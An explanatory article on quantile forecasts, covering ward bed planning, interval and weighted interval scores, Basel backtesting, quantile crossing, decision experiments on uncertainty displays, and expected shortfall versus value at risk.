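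**Users face different costs.** Suppose the hospital kitchen uses the same forecast as the ward's planners, and one meal too many costs it as much as one too few. Its best number is the median, 13. If the forecaster published only 17, the number that suits the ward, the kitchen's average cost would be 28% higher than necessary. An oxygen supplier for whom a shortage is nine times as costly as a surplus would need the 0.9 quantile, 22. Real forecasts have much more varied users. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006), a report on weather and climate forecasts, covers decisions from whether to carry an umbrella to whether to evacuate a city.

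A public agency may well not know what forecasting too low or too high costs each user. The National Research Council concluded that weather-related decisions are too numerous and varied for its report to specify what each user needs. An analyst who works for one hospital can ask its managers about their costs, in which case one number may be enough.

The premise that users can choose the right quantile is the least secure, because they have to know the ratio of their own costs and understand what a quantile level means. After the Red River flood, some users told the survey team that they wanted a single best estimate. Others wanted a full probability distribution, and some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value. The National Research Council describes a private weather company whose customers often asked for the worst case and the forecaster's best guess. Many of them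 preferred outcomes split into a lower 10%, a middle 80% and an upper 10%, which are separated by the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles.

The National Research Council reports that some transport agencies prefer a single forecast because they treat the roads whenever there is any chance of precipitation. A single number at a very high quantile level would suit these agencies better than a forecaster's best guess, which would often be "dry" on days when they would want to act. A forecaster could meet such needs by publishing a few numbers labelled by use, but would first have to find out what the uses are.

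### One forecast for many different losses

The argument also assumes that the published quantiles are good at every level, which a high average score does not guarantee. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues point out that a large improvement in a forecast's overall quality may not benefit a particular user at all, while a small improvement may benefit them notably. Hyunsuk Kim, Michael Mahoney, Isaac Gibbs and Ryan Tibshirani propose a method for this problem in *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses*.

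The method combines the quantile forecasts of several base forecasters. A loss is "proper" if the true quantiles minimize it on average. For every bounded proper loss, the combined forecast should do almost as well over time as the best base forecaster for that loss. Copying one base forecaster would not achieve this, because the best one can differ from loss to loss.

Although there are infinitely many such losses, each is a weighted mixture of the yes-or-no bets described earlier, with one bet for each pair of quantile level and threshold. If the combined forecast does well on all the bets, it will therefore do well on every mixture of them. The method repeats two steps:

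1. Before the outcome is known, it chooses quantiles that minimize the combined forecast's weighted loss relative to the base forecasters, assuming the least favourable outcome.
2. Afterwards, it gives more weight to each bet on which a base forecaster did better than the combined forecast, and less weight where the combined forecast did better. The next forecast therefore concentrates on correcting past weaknesses.

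Kim and colleagues prove that the combined forecast's average loss exceeds that of the best base forecaster by at most

2 × (c + 1/c) × √(log(mNB) / T).

T is the number of forecasts made so far, N the number of quantile levels and B the number of base forecasters. The possible outcomes lie on a grid with m steps, and c controls how quickly the weights change. Four times as many forecasts would halve the limit.

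The limit shrinks slowly. With c = 1, 500 grid steps, 23 quantile levels, 18 base forecasters and 127 weeks, the formula gives about 1.24. The theorem scales every loss to be at most 1, so this limit guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 19,600 weeks. The practical case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

Kim and colleagues tested the new method on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 hospitalizations in the 50 US states, the District of Columbia and the country as a whole. The data covered 127 weeks from December 2020 to June 2023, with forecasts one to four weeks ahead at 23 quantile levels. Research groups had submitted the 18 sets of base forecasts during the pandemic. Kim and colleagues compared the new method with two combined forecasts that researchers had produced at the time, and with a simpler method that uses the pinball loss to reweight the base forecasters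 separately at each quantile level.

The new method generally outperformed both pandemic-era combinations, and by more at longer horizons. It beat the simpler method only slightly on the measure closest to the theorem, which is the worst result on any bet, but by much more on total pinball loss, especially three and four weeks ahead. The two methods performed similarly on the national series.

These comparisons mostly used the learning rate that had worked best in hindsight for both the new method and the simpler one, an advantage the two older combinations did not have. But with c fixed at 1, the new method did at least as well as both of them on the national series at every horizon.

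The method also depends on the quality of the base forecasts. All of its quantiles lie between the lowest and highest values that the base forecasters submitted that week, so it cannot predict a surge above that range. It does not cover unbounded losses or losses that require the full predictive distribution.

### The objection that a range is never wrong

A critic might say that publishing several quantiles lets a forecaster escape blame. If the ward needs 28 beds, a point forecast of 13 was clearly too low by 15. But a forecaster who gave a 0.9 quantile of 22 can reply that demand should exceed it one time in ten, and that this was one of those times.

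A single week can rarely show that a quantile forecast was wrong. Over many weeks, demand should exceed a 0.9 quantile forecast about 10% of the time, and anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can check whether it did. A point forecast is harder to test if the forecaster hasn't said what it represents, because it doesn't imply how often demand should be higher.

The simplest check is coverage:

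coverage of a quantile = number of outcomes at or below the forecast / number of forecasts.

Close to 90% of outcomes should fall at or below a 0.9 quantile, and close to 80% should fall inside an 80% interval. Forecasters often pool results from many places to check this. *EpiFlow* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting disease from wastewater, measures coverage on each date as the share of locations whose interval contained the outcome. Pooling gives more data, but forecasts for 50 states in the same epidemic wave may all be wrong together, so they provide less evidence than 50 unrelated forecasts.

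Intervals with the same coverage can have quantiles with different coverage, so both need checking. On the ward's data, the intervals 9 to 22 and 6.5 to 19.5 both have 85% coverage, but 90% of weeks were at or below 22 and only 85% were at or below 19.5. No week was below 6.5. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) presents a software package that plots both kinds of coverage so that users can spot such differences.

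Coverage alone does not show whether a forecast is useful. Suppose one forecaster gives an interval of 9 to 22 beds every week for 20 weeks. Another knows when flu is spreading and gives 9 to 14 beds in the 15 ordinary weeks and 16 to 30 in the five flu weeks. If both have 80% coverage, the second is more informative, because its intervals average 7.25 beds wide instead of 13. This narrowness is called sharpness. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a forecasting method sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast, such as one based on long-run weather records.

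A narrower interval is an improvement only if it contains the outcome as often as claimed. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp, or narrow, as possible while keeping them calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often outcomes occur.

### Scoring an interval

Users often want one score that takes both properties into account. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to calculate one. For an interval from l to u with stated coverage 1 − α, the interval score for an outcome y is

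(u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or
(u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u.

If y is inside the interval, the score is the interval's width, u − l. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each bed by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score. The interval from 9 to 22 scores 13 if the ward needs 15 beds, and 13 + 10 × 6 = 73 if it needs 28.

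This score penalizes wide intervals. The next table applies it to four intervals, each of which a forecaster might have issued every week as an 80% interval.

| Interval | Weeks inside, of 20 | Width | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 | 6 | 2 | 37.50 | 39.50 |
| 9 to 22 | 17 | 13 | 12.50 | 25.50 |
| 6.5 to 19.5 | 17 | 13 | 15.75 | 28.75 |
| 0 to 60 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60.00 |

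The forecaster who tries to be safe with 0 to 60 is never wrong and has the worst score. The overconfident one also does badly. The plus-or-minus interval has the same width and coverage as 9 to 22, but it scores worse because its misses are larger. (The comparison favours 9 to 22, because those limits come from the same 20 weeks. A real test would use later weeks.)

A forecaster can't expect to improve the score by exaggerating or understating uncertainty. Raising the upper limit by one bed adds 1 to the width every week and takes 10 off the penalty whenever demand is at least one bed above the limit. This improves the expected score only if the chance of such a week is above one in ten, so the best upper limit is the 0.9 quantile. The same reasoning makes the 0.1 quantile the best lower limit. A score that rewards people for reporting what they believe is called a proper score.

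### The weighted interval score

When a forecaster issues a median m and K intervals, the weighted interval score (WIS) combines them:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)] / (K + ½).

*EpiFlow* calls the weighted interval score (WIS) the de facto standard among epidemic forecasters. Suppose a forecast has a median of 13 beds and one interval, from 9 to 22, so K, the number of intervals, is 1. If the ward needs 15 beds, the WIS is (½ × 2 + 0.1 × 13) / 1.5 = 1.53. If it needs 28, the WIS is (½ × 15 + 0.1 × 73) / 1.5 = 9.87.

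The score is in beds and equals the absolute error for a point forecast, so users can compare the two kinds of forecast directly. A point forecast of 13 gets a score of 2 when the ward needs 15 beds and a score of 15 when it needs 28, both worse than the quantile forecast's scores. When the ward needs exactly 13 beds, the point forecast scores 0 and the quantile forecast 0.87. Over the 20 weeks, the point forecast averages 4.65 and the quantile forecast 3.25.

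Analysts can also separate the score into width, penalties for underestimation and penalties for overestimation. For the interval from 9 to 22, the average score of 25.5 consists of 13 for width, 12 for weeks that needed more than 22 beds and 0.5 for the one week that needed fewer than nine. The penalty for shortages is large because the two busiest weeks needed far more than 22 beds, even though the upper limit has exactly the right coverage on these data.

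Because WIS depends on distance, it can disagree with scores based only on the probability given to the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital bed demand, with means of 60 and 80, when 190 beds are needed. The first forecast is better on the logarithmic score because it is more spread out and so gives more probability to exactly 190. The second is better on WIS, at 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are generally closer to 190. The 0.95 quantiles were 118 beds for the first forecast and 128 for the second, so the second would have led a hospital to prepare better, though still with too few beds. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate when a single badly wrong forecast has very serious consequences.

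*Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (Gibson, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that WIS puts more emphasis on periods with the highest counts. This suits hospitals worried about epidemic peaks, but it can hide poor forecasts in quiet periods or small states. WIS also averages over all quantile levels. With 23 levels, the 0.99 quantile contributes only one of 23 terms, so a user who acts on that quantile should check its pinball loss separately.

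### Why high quantiles are hard to check

Checking coverage at a high level requires a long record, because outcomes above the quantile are rare. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, supervisors check a bank's forecast of the 0.99 quantile of its daily trading losses by counting "exceptions", the days when the loss exceeded the forecast, over 250 trading days (about a year).

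A correct 0.99 quantile has 2.5 exceptions on average in that time. If losses exceed the forecast twice as often as claimed, because it is really a 0.98 quantile, the average is only 5. Chance can easily hide a difference this small, so any cut-off leads to many mistakes:

| Reject the model if exceptions reach | Chance of rejecting a correct model | Chance of accepting a 0.98 quantile |
|---|---|---|
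| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% |

For this reason, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision rejected a single cut-off and divided the results into three zones. Zero to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. In the amber zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model, and the multiplier used to calculate the bank's required capital rises with each exception. A correct model has about a 0.03% chance of reaching the red zone.

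By a rough calculation, reducing both kinds of mistake to 5% would take about 1,550 trading days, or six years. By then, the bank's investments and the markets could be very different. The calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, but large losses often come close together, in which case even six years may not be enough. A 0.9 quantile is much easier to check. Over 250 days, a correct one has 25 exceptions on average. If losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, the average is 50, and the two cases would rarely be confused.

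Record length matters even more for events that happen once a year. If the Red River forecasters had issued a correct 0.9 quantile in each of the 12 outlooks, there would still have been a 28% chance that no crest exceeded its forecast quantile. The objection that forecasters can avoid being shown to be wrong is therefore partly right for rare events. Although checking can expose a poor median or 0.9 quantile fairly quickly, a poor 0.99 quantile may go undetected for years.

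### Quantiles that cross

Some forecast errors are visible before the outcome is known. The 0.9 quantile of a distribution cannot be lower than the 0.8 quantile, because at least as much of the distribution must lie below it. When a forecast breaks this rule, its quantiles have crossed.

Crossing can happen when someone fits each quantile separately. Suppose a hospital predicts bed demand from x, the number of flu cases in the previous week, and fits these two lines:

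0.8 quantile = 10 + 0.5x
0.9 quantile = 14 + 0.3x

With 10 cases, the 80% and 90% quantiles are 15 and 17 beds, which is possible. With 30 cases, they are 25 and 23, which is impossible because demand would have an 80% chance of being at most 25 beds but a 90% chance of being at most 23. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross, although the crossing may lie outside the range of values that occur in practice.

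The usual repair is to sort the numbers, so that 23 becomes the 0.8 quantile and 25 the 0.9 quantile. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier proof that sorting never increases the total pinball loss when all levels have equal weight, and they show that it can when the weights differ. Suppose demand turns out to be 23 beds. Before sorting, the 0.8 quantile is two beds too high and has a pinball loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, while the 0.9 quantile has no loss. After sorting, the 0.8 quantile has no loss and the 0.9 quantile has a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. With equal weights, sorting halves the total loss. If the 0.9 level has three times as much weight, sorting raises the total from 0.4 to 0.6.

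Kim and colleagues' method avoids crossing by choosing all the quantiles together. The simpler method they compared it with treats each level separately and sometimes produced many crossings, particularly at high learning rates. Quantiles read from one sorted list of past outcomes, like the ward's, cannot cross, because a higher level always falls at the same place in the list or a later one.

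## Whether people decide better when they are shown quantiles

If the ward's 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles are accurate, the best decision a planner can make with all three is at least as good on average as the best one they can make with only the median, because they can always ignore the extra numbers. People may not make the best decision available, though, and experiments conflict on whether seeing quantiles helps them choose better. People made more profitable decisions about salting roads and catching buses when they could see the uncertainty, but prediction intervals did not help them plan production.

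### Production planning with unequal costs

*Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?* (Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson, 2010) used the task closest to the ward's. Participants set the next week's production for a series of products. In one version, each unit of underproduction cost twice as much as a unit of overproduction, and in the other it cost half as much. Participants saw a point forecast, a 50% prediction interval or a 95% prediction interval.

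The intervals did not improve decisions. They also made participants respond less to the costs, so people were less inclined to produce extra when shortages were expensive or to limit production when surpluses were expensive.

With costs of 2 and 1, the best production level is the 0.67 quantile, which neither interval gave directly. The upper end of a 50% interval is the 0.75 quantile and the upper end of a 95% interval is the 0.975 quantile, so participants had to find a point between the middle of the interval and its upper end.

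Goodwin and colleagues suggest a simple rule for doing this, and found that it would give nearly optimal decisions with 85% intervals. One rule with that property is to average the two ends of the interval, weighted by the costs:

production = (2 × upper end + 1 × lower end) / 3.

If demand is normal, this rule gives a level 0.48 standard deviations above the mean with an 85% interval, close to the best level of 0.43. A 95% interval would give 0.65, and a 50% interval would give 0.22. On the ward, where the costs are 4 and 1, the rule gives 19.4 beds from the 80% interval of 9 to 22, which would cost about 1% more than the minimum.

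The participants also had little to gain from choosing the right quantile. With normally distributed demand and costs of 2 and 1, producing the mean costs about 10% more than producing the best quantity, whereas with costs of 9 and 1 it costs more than twice as much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't work out the right quantile unaided, but weaker evidence about decisions in which one error is far worse than the other.

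In a later experiment, *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal compared people who saw only past demand with people who also read scenarios for the coming period. Those who read the scenarios made production decisions further from the optimum. A scenario has no probability attached, so the result is better evidence about the effect of showing best and worst cases than about the effect of showing labelled quantiles.

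### Salting the roads

Weather experiments have usually found more benefit from uncertainty information. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes three. In the first, 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. They earned one real dollar for every $1,000 left in their virtual budget above $24,000. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 1/6, or about 17%.

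All the students saw a forecast of the overnight low. One group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, another saw it as a number of "days like this" out of 100, and a third saw a recommendation based on the 17% rule. The results below are for the 150 students who began with the more accurate forecasts. The last two columns cover nights when the chance of freezing was close to 17%.

| Shown with the temperature | Average cost above the optimum, per night | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) | Salted when they shouldn't have | Failed to salt when they should have |
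|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Showing students the chance of freezing removed about a third of the avoidable cost. It was especially useful in the second half of the game, when the forecasts became less accurate. Salting was the right choice every night in that half because the chance of freezing was always above 17%. On a comparable set of nights, students who saw the chance salted 72% of the time, and the others 58%.

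But the students used the probabilities badly near the threshold. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students shown percentages failed to salt on 65% of nights, more often than students given no uncertainty information. Students who reported a percentage cut-off put it at about 31% on average. Only two of the 155 students who saw a probability mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

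The advantage also depended on which forecasts the students saw first. Among the other 134 students, who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference to decisions, even after the forecasts improved.

### A flood game at a conference

In *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013) ran a shorter game with 98 people at a geosciences conference, mostly researchers and forecasting professionals. Opening a gate to protect a town cost 2,000 tokens, and leaving it closed during a flood cost 7,000. Players first made six decisions, seeing an expected river level, an error band and the probability of a flood each time. They then faced the same six cases in a different order, without the probabilities and, for the first four, without the error bands.

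In the second game, 72 of the 98 players finished with less money than in the first, and 14 finished with more. The average drop was 3,000 tokens from a starting purse of 30,000.

The cost-loss rule, which is to open the gate when the chance of a flood is above 2,000/7,000, or about 29%, explains much of the drop. In the first game, the majority vote followed this rule in all six rounds. In the second, the majority opened the gate in two rounds when the chance was only 10% or 13%. In one of these rounds, the forecast was 3.81 metres and the town would flood above 3.9 metres. Only 6% of players opened the gate when they knew that the error was plus or minus 0.07 metres and the chance of a flood was 10%. Without that information, 83% did, presumably because 3.81 looks close to 3.9.

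The order of play may account for some of this. Everyone played the version without uncertainty information second, and it began with a flood that caught 86 players unprepared. In the next round, the 3.81-metre case, 72 of those 86 opened the gate. The players also had only tokens at stake. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge the small number of rounds and the lack of real consequences, so the game is better used to illustrate how a probability can prevent a needless precaution than to measure how much money that saves.

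### Catching a bus with 50 dots

The best evidence for showing quantiles comes from Fernandes, Walls and colleagues' *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). They randomly assigned 408 online participants to different displays, and each participant decided 40 times when to arrive at a bus stop. Participants lost virtual coins for waiting at the stop and for missing the bus. The coins added between $0.96 and $2.40 to a base payment of $1.25.

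One of the displays was a quantile dot plot, in which every dot stands for an equal share of the probability. The ward's 20 weeks could be plotted this way, with a dot for each week above the number of beds needed. Without calculating with quantile levels, a planner who accepts a 20% chance of a shortage can count off the four dots furthest to the right, at 19, 22, 28 and 40 beds, and staff 17 beds, the next dot down.

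By the last decision, participants who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than those who saw only the most likely arrival time (95% interval 2 to 8 points). The dots removed more than half of the avoidable loss. Decisions also became more consistent. A graph of the cumulative distribution did nearly as well, and both did better than a conventional drawing of 50% and 95% intervals.

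Three other groups read a single quantile in words, such as an 85% chance that the bus would arrive in five minutes or later. The groups with 60% and 99% levels did nearly as well as a group with 20 dots, but the 85% group did about as badly as people with no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may read 85% and 99% as much the same "high chance", and so take too much risk with the 85% time. This fits the results better than their point that a single level can't suit every balance of costs, which doesn't fully explain them. If people had simply acted on the time they read, a level between two good ones should have been reasonably good too.

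### Ordering too close to the average

People often choose badly even when they know the whole distribution. In a typical newsvendor experiment, participants know the prices and the probabilities of demand, which is enough to find the best order. They still tend to order an amount between average demand and the best quantity, a tendency known as the pull-to-center effect. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) combined 24 papers and found the effect very stable across studies. Whether it was stronger for high-margin or low-margin products varied with the design of the experiment.

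On the ward, the effect would matter most if a missing bed were nine times as bad as an empty one. The best number of beds would then be 22. A planner who stopped about halfway between the mean and 22 would staff 19, and the total loss from missing and empty beds would be 8% higher than necessary.

*Newsvendor "Pull-to-Center" Effect* attributes much of the bias to people reacting to the latest demand. When the best order is low, the latest demand is usually higher than the order, which tempts people to order more. *Overconfidence in Newsvendor Orders* found that people who were too sure of their estimates made more biased orders, and that this overconfidence accounted for almost a third of the ordering mistakes. Reducing overconfidence experimentally also reduced the bias. Quantiles might help people avoid these mistakes, since they show the spread that overconfident people underestimate,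 but most of the ordering mistakes would remain.

Enough practice can help. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* tested people in a nearly continuous game. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from Culverhouse College of Business, reports that they saw a result every few seconds, for hundreds of outcomes instead of a few dozen, and that their decisions improved. A ward that sets its beds once a week would need years to get as much feedback. Lau, Hasija and Bearden (2014), in *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered*, found that the pull-to-center pattern held for groups but that individuals varied widely, so a correction that helps the average planner could make some planners' decisions worse.

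### Other ways to misread a range

A display can draw attention to the middle of a distribution. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four kinds of uncertainty display with and without a marked mean, and found that adding the mean slightly biased people's judgments and decisions. In pilot tests of the bus displays, a marked best estimate also made little difference. Removing the median from a chart is therefore unlikely to stop people from acting on it.

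People also misread the ends of an interval. Some treat them as hard limits, as many people did with the two river levels forecast for Grand Forks. Fernandes and colleagues describe people who mistake the lower end of an interval for the day's high temperature for the forecast of the overnight low. On the ward, a manager could read "9 to 22 beds" as the quietest and busiest days of the week. Writing "one week in ten will need more than 22 beds" would prevent both misreadings.

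Students in the road-salting experiment trusted forecasts more when they included the chance of freezing. This suggests that showing uncertainty can increase trust, although forecasters may worry that a wide range will make them look incompetent. But students trusted inaccurate forecasts less in every format, and a percentage doesn't look vague in the way that "9 to 22 beds" does. The experiment doesn't show how a manager would react to a wide interval from one forecaster and a narrow one from another.

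Showing people several forecasts at once creates a further difficulty. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, ran three experiments in which people chose between spending $1,000 on blankets for alpacas and risking a $5,000 loss if the night was freezing. Participants gave more weight to the worst forecast than to the best when the forecasts were evenly spread, and tended to discount an outlying forecast when most of the others clustered together. A manager who receives separate quantiles from five models may therefore act on how the curves look together, and might be better off with one combined forecast.

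### Four ways to give the ward's forecast

The hospital could present the same distribution in at least four ways. None of these experiments compared all four.

| Format | What the manager reads | What the manager still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | "An 80% chance of needing 9 to 22 beds" | Choose a number to suit the costs |
| Threshold probability | "A 15% chance of needing more than 20 beds" | Decide what chance is too high |
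| One cost-matched quantile | "17 beds, with a 20% chance of needing more" | Check that the assumed costs are right |
| Recommendation | "Staff 17 beds" | Decide whether to follow it |

The interval leaves the manager the hardest task, and the production experiment suggests that many people won't do it well. A threshold probability helped the road-salting students, but they set their cut-offs too high. A hospital could avoid this mistake by printing the right cut-off beside the forecast. A dot plot would suit a manager who makes the decision often and has to weigh the costs each time.

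There is a strong case for giving a busy manager with stable costs just the one quantile that matches those costs. People rarely work out the critical ratio for themselves, and their choices drift toward the average even when they know the distribution. An analyst who calculates the 0.8 quantile has already done the part of the job that people do worst, but this helps only if the manager uses the number unchanged.

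Getting the manager to do that may be hard. The recommendation to salt was in effect a cost-matched quantile forecast, because it was given whenever the 1/6 quantile of the overnight low was at or below freezing. Yet students who received the recommendation without a probability did not do significantly better than those who saw only the temperature, even though they would have done perfectly by following it.

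LeClerc suspected that the students distrusted advice based on a tolerance for risk that wasn't their own. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc therefore explained the 17% rule to one group and its long-run benefits to another. Neither explanation significantly improved the average outcome, although students given the plain recommendation or the mathematical explanation made somewhat fewer mistakes near the threshold. In a third experiment, 178 students saw the temperature, either alone or with a recommendation and a probability. Expected costs were 6% to 8% lower for those who saw all three. No group saw a probability without a recommendation, so the experiment can't show how much the recommendation added.

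The main objection to giving only one quantile is that it hides the forecaster's assumption about costs. "17 beds" mixes the forecast with the decision, which *Choice under uncertainty* warns against. A manager who weighs the costs differently can't tell from the number 17 that the forecaster made a different assumption. A manager who mistakes 17 for the expected demand might add five beds for safety, even though 17 already includes a margin. The same manager would also find that demand was below the "forecast" in 15 of the 20 weeks and might conclude that the forecaster was bad at forecasting.

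The hospital can answer most of this objection in one sentence: "Staff 17 beds if a missing bed is four times as bad as an empty one, or 22 if it is nine times as bad." A manager can read that in a few seconds without knowing what a quantile is. Judging by the second road-salting experiment, the explanation may not persuade a sceptical manager to follow the advice, but a manager who disagrees about how much worse a missing bed is can use it to choose a different number.

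## What quantiles leave out about extreme losses, totals and sequences

A manager who staffs 22 beds, the ward's 0.9 quantile, can't tell from that number whether a shortage would be one bed or 18. The manager also can't add the 22 to another ward's quantile to plan for the whole hospital, or combine seven daily quantiles to plan for a week.

### The average of the worst cases

Expected shortfall measures how bad the outcomes beyond a quantile are. At level τ, it is the average outcome in the worst 1 − τ of cases. The worst 10% of the ward's 20 weeks are the two that needed 28 and 40 beds, so the 0.9 expected shortfall is 34 beds. Unlike the 0.9 quantile, it would have been higher, at 44 beds, if the busiest week had needed 60. Gneiting gives an equivalent definition, the average of all the quantiles above level τ:

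ES = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ q(β) dβ, with β running from τ to 1,

where q(β) is the quantile at level β.

Bank regulators used to set capital for trading losses with a high quantile of those losses, called value at risk. A trading desk that loses more than 10 million on one day in a hundred has the same value at risk whether it loses 11 million or 500 million on that day. *Revised market risk framework* (Bank for International Settlements, 2017) reports that weaknesses in the rules left banks' trading positions materially undercapitalised before the 2007–08 financial crisis. The Basel Committee (2016) therefore replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the quantile, to capture "tail risk".

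The new rules use expected shortfall at level 0.975 instead of the old rules' 0.99 quantile. If losses are normal, the change makes almost no difference, because the two measures are 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If losses follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, expected shortfall is 11% higher than the quantile.

Countries have been slow to adopt the change. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan already apply the rules, the EU will start in January 2027, and the UK expects to apply the part on banks' own models from 2028. US regulators proposed a new version in March 2026. On 1 December, EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize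 its capital rules.

### Why expected shortfall needs a partner

A supervisor can judge which of two banks forecasts its 0.99 quantile better by comparing their average pinball losses. This works because a quantile is "elicitable", meaning that some score is lowest on average only at the true value. Gneiting proved that expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own.

An example shows why. Investment A always loses 10, while investment B loses 100 with 1% probability and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of 10 at the 0.9 level. If a fair coin decides which one the bank holds, the worst 10% of cases consist of a 0.5% chance of losing 100 and a 9.5% chance of losing 10, so the expected shortfall is 14.5.

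No score can always be lowest on average at the true expected shortfall. If one were, a forecast of 10 would be best for both A and B. It would then also be best for the coin toss, because any forecast's average score there is halfway between its averages for A and B. But the right answer for the coin toss is 14.5. Means and quantiles don't have this problem, because if two investments have the same mean, a coin toss between them has that mean too, and the same is true of a quantile.

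Forecasting the quantile as well avoids the problem. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), observe that once the quantile is fixed, the average loss beyond it is an ordinary mean, which is easy to score. Staffing 22 beds would have left the ward short by a total of 24 beds over 20 weeks, or 1.2 a week. Shortages would have occurred in 10% of those weeks, so the average shortage when one occurred would have been 1.2 / 0.1 = 12 beds, and the expected shortfall is 22 + 12 = 34 beds.

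Fissler and Ziegel later proved that one score can judge both numbers together. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of such scores. For a quantile forecast q, an expected shortfall forecast e and a loss y, one of them is

pinball loss of q + exp(−e) × [q + max(y − q, 0)/(1 − τ) − e − 1].

If q is the true quantile, the terms q + max(y − q, 0)/(1 − τ) average out to the true expected shortfall, as in the ward calculation. The second part of the score is then lowest on average when e equals that value. (Losses should be in units that keep e small, or the exponential makes the second part negligible.)

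Fissler and colleagues point out that a supervisor can test whether a bank's expected shortfall forecasts are correct without any such score. The score is necessary for comparing forecasts, and their simulation shows why comparison matters. They generated 250 days of returns around a mean that changed daily, and repeated this 10,000 times. One forecasting method used each day's mean, while the other used only the long-run distribution. When the bank had the better method, it passed both the traditional tests of correctness and the tests comparing the two methods' scores 87% to 94% of the time. When the bank had the cruder method and the supervisor's standard method was better, the bank still tended to pass the traditional tests, because its forecasts were correct given how little information it used. The comparative tests showed that the bank's method was worse than the supervisor's.

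A forecaster who publishes many high quantiles already provides much of the information needed to estimate expected shortfall. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) uses this idea to check expected shortfall indirectly, by testing several quantiles at once. For normal losses, the average of four evenly spaced quantiles from level 0.975 to 0.99375 is 2.20 standard deviations, 6% below the true expected shortfall of 2.34. The gap would be wider with fatter tails, because losses above the highest published quantile would make up more of the expected shortfall.

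### Two loans and two wards

Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. Each loan has a 96% chance of losing nothing, so the 0.95 quantile of its loss is 0. The chance that neither loan fails is 0.96² = 92.16%, which leaves a 7.84% chance of at least one loss. That is more than 5%, so the 0.95 quantile of the total loss is 100.

| | One loan | Sum of the two separate figures | Both loans together |
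|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 4% | – | 7.84% |
| 0.95 quantile | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.95 expected shortfall | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

For one loan, the worst 5% of cases consist of 4% with a loss of 100 and 1% with no loss, so the average loss is 80. For the pair, they consist of 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100, so the average loss is 103.2.

A bank that set aside each loan's 0.95 quantile would therefore set aside nothing, although it would lose money more than one time in 20. The quantile also makes a single loan of twice the size look safer than two separate loans, because the single loan has a 4% chance of losing 200 and so has a 0.95 quantile of 0. Its expected shortfall is 160, which correctly makes it look riskier. Unlike value at risk, expected shortfall is what Emmer and colleagues call "coherent", which means, among other things, that its value for a total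 never exceeds the sum of its values for the parts.

The hospital could make the same mistake. If it had two independent wards, each with the demand in the 20 weeks of records, their 0.9 quantiles would add up to 44 beds. But the 0.9 quantile of their total demand, calculated from all 400 pairs of weeks, is 48. The sum is too low mainly because each ward has a 5% chance of needing 40 beds, so the chance that at least one of them does is 9.75%. At the 0.95 level the sum is too high, since the two quantiles add up to 56 and the total's quantile is 53. If the wards' demand always rose and fell together, the quantiles would add up exactly.

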